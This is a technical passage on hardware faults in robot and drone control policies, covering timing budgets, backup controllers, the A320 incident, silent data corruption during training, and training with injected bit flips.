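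In the tipping-robot example, the robot's lean grows by 20% per step without a command, and the robot can't recover once it leans beyond 0.75 in either direction. Suppose the chip crashes when the lean is 0.05 and the last command was −0.07. The host can hold that command, send zero, or switch to a crude backup controller with a gain of 0.4 instead of the policy's 0.7.

| Steps since the crash | Lean if the host holds the last command | Lean with no command | Lean with the backup controller |
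|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.27 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 8 | −0.94 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Holding the last command works best for a single missed step, but it topples the robot within eight steps. Sending no command delays the fall until step 15. The backup controller keeps the robot upright even though it is much weaker than the policy.

Many walking policies on real robots send target angles for the joints instead of torques, and a separate controller in each joint moves it towards its target. Holding the last command then freezes the robot's posture, which may be harmless with both feet on the ground but not in mid-stride. Sending no torque makes the legs go limp, so a standing robot collapses.

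Backup control is also harder on a real walker than in the example, because the robot may need to put a foot down before it can stand still. The backup controller should run on a separate processor with its own copy of the measurements, or the same fault may disable both controllers. To take over without a jolt, it has to track the robot's state continuously, even before the alarm goes off.

If the robot can't keep standing, it can try a *controlled descent*, bending its knees and lowering its body to the floor. A torso that drops freely by 0.9 metres hits the ground at about 4.2 metres per second, while one lowered the same distance over one second moves at an average of 0.9 metres per second. The motors and controller must keep working for that second, and there must be space around the robot. The heavy robot may then block someone's way, but this is usually better than falling on them.

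Conventional machine safety relies heavily on cutting the power, but this can make a balancing robot fall. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Until a standard defines the safe state for a particular type of robot, its designer has to define it and show by testing that the robot can reach it from any part of its stride.

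### A timing budget

The alarm and the repair must both finish while the robot can still recover:

time to alarm + time to repair + time until the motors respond < time left.

The time left depends on the fault. In the worst case, every wrong command pushes the robot at full strength in the direction it is already leaning. For a body that tips like a weight on a one-metre stick,

time left = 0.32 seconds × ln(2 / (1 + *s*)),

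where *s* is the robot's lean at the moment of the fault, as a share of the largest lean from which it can recover. An upright robot has about 220 milliseconds. One that is already halfway to the limit has only 92.

Suppose the host verifies the walker's weights once every ten control steps. The speeds below are assumptions, and a designer would have to measure them on the real hardware.

| Stage | Longest time |
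|---|---|
| Waiting for the next check | 80 ms |
| Calculating the checksum at 100 megabytes per second | 0.7 ms |
| Reloading the weights at 30 megabytes per second | 2.4 ms |
| Waiting for the next control step | 8 ms |
| Motor response | 10 ms |
| Total | about 101 ms |

This is fast enough for an upright robot, but too slow for one halfway to the limit. Checking every five steps instead of every ten reduces the total to about 61 milliseconds, which is fast enough for both. Checking once a second would be too slow for either, even if the reload took no time. The designer should leave a generous margin, because at the deadline even the strongest correct command can only stop the lean from growing.

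Most of the delay comes from waiting for the check, so a faster connection to the accelerator would shorten it only slightly. The host could also reload the weights before every step without checking them. That would take 30% of each 8-millisecond step, but a flipped weight would affect only one step.

Slower faults, such as the wrong weight that took 29 steps to topple the robot in the earlier example, leave more time. But the designer can't know which fault will occur, so has to plan for the fast ones.

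Large networks are much harder to reload in time. The planner in Xie and colleagues' tests has 7.9 billion weights. At 10 gigabytes per second, reloading them as 8-bit numbers would take about 0.8 seconds. If a network of that size controlled a walking robot's legs directly, a reload would be too slow to prevent a fast fall, and the robot would need error-correcting memory or a backup controller.

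Repeating a calculation can also take too long. On the desktop processor that Hsiao and colleagues used, recomputing the drone's control stage took 0.46 milliseconds, planning a new path took 83 milliseconds and building a new map of the surroundings took 289 milliseconds. A walking robot could repeat the control stage within a single step, but it would already be falling if it had to wait for the map before moving its legs.

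The same time budget is usually too short for a full restart after a crash. A watchdog that waits for two missed steps uses 16 milliseconds, which leaves an upright robot about 200 milliseconds. If the accelerator and its driver need two seconds to restart, a backup controller has to keep the robot standing until they are ready.

### The Airbus A320 case

Protection can fail even in a conventional controller with redundant computers, as happened on a JetBlue Airbus A320 on 30 October 2025. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when it pitched down without a command. It lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the preliminary findings on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that collects American accident records. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA,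 the movement lasted 4 to 5 seconds and probably occurred while one flight-control computer was taking over from another.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The remedy was to replace L104, a recent version of the computer's software, with an earlier one. *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July 2026 by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), still describes a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor". Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, but calls this a guess.

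If Airbus is right about the software, an update removed protection that the earlier version provided on the same hardware. A robot maker should therefore repeat its fault tests after every software update, including updates that don't change the policy. The tests should also cover the moment when a backup controller takes over, since the aircraft probably pitched down during such a switch.

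## Faults during training, and training policies to tolerate faults

A fault can also occur while the policy is learning, either on the training computer or on a robot that keeps adjusting its weights in service. The error may become part of the finished policy, and a checksum calculated after training would not detect it, because the weights would already be wrong. But further learning can remove it, because each update moves the weights towards better results, whatever the error's cause.

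### Early and late faults

In the grid world, Wan and colleagues flipped random bits in the stored policy during one of about 1,000 training *episodes* (attempts at the task). Early flips at low bit error rates had almost no effect on the final success rate, but late flips at higher rates did lasting damage because they destroyed what the agent had learned when little time remained to relearn it.

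More training repaired most of this damage. After bit flips in episode 900, both the neural network and the lookup table eventually returned to a success rate above 95%, though the table needed about twice as many episodes.

Learning can't repair a stuck bit, but the agent can sometimes work around it. If a bit stuck at 0 corrupts the value of one cell on the board, the agent gradually finds a path that avoids the cell. In the neural network, bits stuck at 0 did little harm up to a bit error rate of 0.7%, while bits stuck at 1 made training fail at 0.2%. Above a certain error rate, another 1,000 episodes brought no clear improvement. By then the agent was rarely trying new actions, so it had little chance of finding a way around the defect.

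When engineers train a policy once and then test it on a healthy machine, a fault late in training is more dangerous than an early one, which mostly causes delay. This is especially true if they keep only the last set of weights. They should save several sets during training and test each before choosing one.

### An alarm on falling returns

Wan and colleagues use the return to detect faults during training. If it falls by more than 25% within 50 episodes, their program assumes that a passing fault has occurred and raises the *exploration rate*, the share of actions that the agent picks at random:

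new rate = old rate + *α* × min(*d*, *d* × *t*/*T*).

Here *d* is the drop as a share of the highest return, *t* is the episode in which the fault occurs, and *T* is the number of episodes after which exploration normally settles at a low level (100 in the tests). The factor *α* was 0.4 for the network and 0.8 for the table. If the network's return drops by 40% at episode 50, the exploration rate rises by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The same drop at episode 500 raises it by 16 percentage points, because by then the agent explores much less on its own.

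A second rule covers permanent faults. If the return is still below half its maximum once exploration has settled, the program resets the exploration rate to its starting value and lowers it more slowly than before.

With these rules, almost all transient faults in the first 800 episodes became harmless, and later ones did much less damage. The harm from permanent faults fell by only about 10%.

The method suits a simulator better than a physical walker, because on a real robot more exploration means more random torques and probably more falls. Fifty full runs of the simulated walker take nearly seven minutes, so the alarm can protect the learning process but is too slow to protect a robot that is about to fall. A worn motor or a slippery floor could also set off the alarm.

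The alarm also relies on a correct return. Suppose a defect adds 3 metres per second to the walker's measured speed and also damages the policy, so that the walker stands still. Its return then matches that of a healthy walker moving at 3 metres per second, so there is no alarm. If the measured speed is stuck at 3 metres per second, the problem is worse, because standing earns as much reward as walking and training doesn't favour walking.

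The value of a false reward determines how long it does damage. Slooff and colleagues tested Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.7, at which each update keeps only 30% of the old value. An error of 2 therefore shrinks to 0.6, 0.18 and then 0.05 over three correct updates. NaN never fades, because any sum that includes it is also NaN. Infinite values can also spread. In a simulated traffic-light controller, one infinite value corrupted less than 4% of the table of learned values but increased the vehicles' total waiting time 148-fold.

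Soft actor-critic also reuses old rewards. With common settings, the program stores a million steps and draws 256 of them for each new step, so it uses a wrong reward about 256 times before discarding it. The program should therefore reject NaN and infinite values before storing them, and a separate machine should recalculate a sample of the rewards.

### Several robots sharing one policy

In *FRL-FI*, several simulated robots learn one policy together. Each robot trains its own copy and sends the weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. If a bit flip changes a weight in one of 12 robots by 1.28, and the server averages all 12 equally, the average changes by only about 0.11. A fault on the server can reach every robot without being reduced by averaging, and server faults did more damage than robot faults in both the grid world and the drone task.

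Averaging would not help against NaN, however. If the robots exchanged floating-point weights, a NaN from one robot would turn the shared weight into NaN for all of them.

*FRL-FI* uses the same kind of alarm on falling returns, with a delay of 50 episodes in the grid world and 200 for the drones. If only one robot's return drops, the program attributes the fault to that robot and replaces its weights with a saved copy from the server. If more than half of the returns drop, it attributes the fault to the server and restores the server's own saved copy. This kept the success rate above 96% in the grid world and brought the drones' flight distance back to nearly normal.

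The rule is a sensible first guess, but a change in the weather could also lower most of the robots' returns at once. The server saves a new copy after every five exchanges of weights, so the latest copy may already be damaged by the time an alarm goes off. Keeping several older copies too would be safer.

### Damage that leaves the score normal

Some faults during training hardly change the score. The best evidence comes from language models. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. They compared each run with a fault-free run on the same data in the same order.

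For most of the bits tested, the model's final score stayed close to normal, but its weights always differed from those of the fault-free run. Faults did the most harm in the *backward pass*, the part of training that calculates how to change each weight.

The effect on training depended heavily on how often faults occurred. Without faults, the 60-million-weight model reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. The loss was 7.38 with faults in every step, 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten, and 4.30 with faults in one step out of 1,000.

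The size of the initial disturbance poorly predicts the final damage. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), another study of language-model training, some large errors fade while others bias later updates and cause lasting harm. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which covers permanent defects, warns that silent errors can accumulate over billions of updates.

Altenbernd and colleagues detect harmful faults by watching for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates, and then recompute the latest step. In longer runs, faults raised the smallest model's loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputing brought it back to 3.50. The check slowed training by about 1%. They switched the faults off while recomputing, so a defect that repeats its error could be harder to correct.

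A robot's policy may be more vulnerable to subtle damage because it also determines which situations the robot experiences during training. A small change in the weights might leave the average return unchanged but keep a walking robot from ever practising how to recover from a particular kind of stumble. Small policies take little compute to train, so engineers can train the same policy on two machines of the same type with the same random seed and compare the final weights. If the software is fully repeatable, any difference points to a fault.

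### Training with flipped bits

Engineers can also introduce errors on purpose so that the policy learns to tolerate them. The clearest example for robots is *BERRY*, the simulation study of low-voltage drones. Its policy is a network that estimates the future reward of each of 25 actions, and the drone takes the action with the highest estimate. A second copy of the network, updated less often, provides stable targets for learning.

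1. The drone takes an action, and the program stores the state, action, reward and next state.
2. The program draws a batch of stored steps.
3. In the *clean pass*, it compares the network's estimates with the targets and calculates the gradient *g*, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error.
4. In the *perturbed pass*, it converts the weights of both copies to 8-bit numbers, flips random bits at the chosen error rate and calculates a second gradient, *g*′, on the same batch.
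5. It updates the original, unflipped weights with both gradients:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (*g* + *g*′).

The clean gradient preserves normal performance, while the other gradient favours weights that still work when some bits are wrong. The table shows success rates averaged over 500 maps of faulty memory cells.

| Bit error rate | Ordinary policy | Policy trained with flips |
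|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.05% | 78.2% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

Training with bit flips more than doubled the success rate at a bit error rate of 1%, without reducing performance on fault-free hardware. It also worked with error patterns measured on two real chips, including one whose errors lined up in columns.

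In the tipping-robot example, such training could in principle help by dividing the correction among ten weights of −0.07 instead of using a single weight of −0.7. An 8-bit format fitted to these smaller weights could use steps of 0.001, so flipping the top bit of one weight would change it from −0.07 to 0.058. The total gain would drop from 0.7 to 0.57, and the robot would still recover.

### Learning on the faulty chip

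The drone can also continue training on the low-voltage chip and learn to work around that chip's weak cells. At 70% of the lowest error-free voltage, a policy succeeded in 63.8% of flights before this extra training and in 84.8% after 6,000 training steps on the chip. That is almost as often as an ordinary policy at full voltage (85.2%).

In *FortiSky*, Wan and colleagues extended this approach to several drones that share what they learn. Drones at low voltage exchange weights with the server half as often, which gives them more time to adapt to their own chips and limits the spread of their errors. The table shows the success rates with random low-voltage errors.

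| Share of lowest error-free voltage | Ordinary policy | *FortiSky* |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| 74% | 67.6% | 90.2% |
| 70% | 24.2% | 88.6% |

According to the voltage measurements in *BERRY*, about 2% of the bits are wrong at the lowest of these voltages. The *FortiSky* result is therefore a clear advance, at least in simulation. It is less clear how much of the advance came from learning on the chip, because a version trained entirely beforehand still succeeded in 87.6% of flights at that voltage. Sharing weights between drones may have helped.

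Learning on the chip makes sense for weak cells because they stay in the same places. It offers no particular protection against particle strikes, which can flip any bit.

### Tests in neutron beams

Drone policies trained with bit flips have been tested mainly in simulators, but an image network trained to tolerate faults has been tested in a neutron beam. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) describe this network, DieHardNet, in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*. During training, they corrupted the output of a random layer for 75% of the images, because training failed when they corrupted it for all of them. They also capped each unit's output at 6, moved this cap ahead of the normalization step and added a filter for NaN values.

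DieHardNet is known for cutting critical errors, meaning faults that change the network's answer, without slowing the network down. It cut them by up to 100 times in one software test, but by much less in beam tests.

| Test | Reduction in critical errors |
|---|---|
| Software faults, images in 10 classes | 10.65% to 0.10%, about 100 times |
| Software faults, images in 100 classes | 10.53% to 1.80%, about 6 times |
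| Neutron beam, older graphics processor | 3.5 times |
| Neutron beam, newer processor without error-correcting memory | 1.2 times |
| Neutron beam, newer processor with error-correcting memory | 2.7 times |

The factor of 100 is also imprecise, because 0.10% of the 2,000 faults injected into each network is only two critical errors. The true factor could plausibly be as low as 30. Accuracy without faults dropped from 92.2% to 91.3%.

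The improvement came mainly from measures other than training with faults. In a separate software test with 10 classes, faults lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points. Capping the outputs reduced this loss to 10.6 points, and adding training with faults reduced it only slightly further, to 9.4. All the measures together reduced it to 5.9. For a walking policy, capping the hidden units may therefore be the better first step, because it is simple and needs no model of the faults.

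Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that training with whole blocks of wrong values made the network more reliable, but training with single wrong values did not. A large image network probably learns nothing from single wrong values because it can already tolerate them. A small walking policy might learn more, but nobody seems to have tested this.

In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) tested a chip design that keeps learning while it runs. It uses a *spiking* network, whose units exchange brief pulses, to recognize handwritten digits. In neutron-beam runs of about 20 minutes, its accuracy stayed near 82% whether learning was on or off. In six runs of about four hours with learning on, accuracy dropped abruptly twice.

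Simulations using the flip rate measured in the beam showed the partial recovery from accumulated flips. The benefit was clearest with 120 hours of simulated beam time between rounds of learning. Accuracy often dropped early, but the learning version tended to stabilize and end up more accurate than the version with fixed weights.

At the measured rate, 120 hours would flip roughly 360 of the 10,240 bits in use, or 3.5%. The same exposure on the ground would take about 17 million years. The result is therefore more relevant to a spacecraft or a badly worn memory than to a warehouse robot, which can reload its weights. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that the abrupt drops during beam exposure involved faults outside the stored weights, which their simulations did not include.

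### Why noise on actions is not enough

Soft actor-critic already adds randomness during training, which might seem to prepare a policy for hardware faults. But it adds the randomness to the action, after the network has computed it. In the tipping-robot example, a random error *e* in the command changes the next lean to

*x*′ = 1.2*x* − 0.7*x* + *e* = 0.5*x* + *e*.

The policy's response is still correct, so training with errors in its actions can teach it to recover from a wrong command and should help with one-step faults. In *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), simulated walkers trained with small random errors in their actions learned to tolerate such errors.

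A wrong weight, such as the one that cut the gain to 0.1, changes how the network responds. This never happens during ordinary training, because the network always has its correct weights when it responds to a random action.

Adding noise to the weights during training doesn't necessarily teach a network to tolerate faults. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) uses such noise to help an agent try new behaviour. In methods that learn from stored steps, such as soft actor-critic, only the exploring copy of the network has altered weights, and the program trains the unaltered network on that copy's data. That data may be useful, but unlike the perturbed pass in *BERRY*, this training doesn't directly reward a network for working with wrong weights.

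### Would it keep a walker upright?

No published study appears to have trained a walking policy with bit flips and then tested whether it stays upright after a single stored fault. Training with weakened motors, as in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, might help with a chip fault that makes one torque too small, but a corrupted network weight can also push a joint in the wrong direction.

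Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) provide the closest evidence in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. They trained simulated humanoids with an *evolution strategy*, which tests many copies of a policy with slightly different weights and moves towards those that score well. It therefore favours weights that still work well after small random changes. The resulting policies withstood such changes much better than those trained by a more conventional method, although both kinds could walk equally well. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units, like the walker's default policy.

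This is encouraging, but the random changes had a standard deviation of only 0.02 and affected all of the roughly 167,000 weights. Flipping the top bit of a single weight can change it by 1.28, which is 64 times that standard deviation. The advantage also may not be general. When *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) added noise to the image-processing weights of policies that play video games, no training method was consistently the most robust, and two conventional methods tolerated the noise better than the rest.

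The drone results are also hard to apply to a walker. At a BER of 1%, the drone's network has about 90,000 wrong bits, while a particle strike on the ground usually flips one. *BERRY* includes a test with an average of about one wrong bit per drone, in which the trained policy succeeded in 89.2% of flights, but it gives no result for an ordinary policy at that error rate. The test's 500 fault maps, with about one flip each, also cover only some 600 of the network's nearly nine million bits, so it could easily have missed a few very dangerous ones.

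For the drone, training only has to keep the best action's score above the others, whereas the walker needs six accurate torques. *BERRY* also injects flips only when it calculates the gradients. The drone flies with correct weights during training, so it never encounters the situations that a wrong weight would lead to. That experience could be essential for a walker, because a lasting fault can gradually push the body into postures that a fault-free policy never reaches.

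An engineer could adapt the method by flipping one random bit in the actor at the start of a training run and keeping it flipped until the run ends. The actor would still need some fault-free runs. The critic could keep its correct weights because it doesn't run on the robot. A million training steps make up only 1,000 full runs, enough to try 1,000 of the 571,392 bits in the walker's weights, so the policy would have to learn a general tolerance rather than a response to each flip. Flipping only the two highest bits of each weight would reduce the number of possible flips to 142,848.

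The policy trained with bit flips and an ordinary one should then go through the same exhaustive test of single-bit flips, with several random seeds for each. A third group of policies, trained with pushes but no flips, would show whether any improvement comes from tolerance to wrong weights or from better balance.
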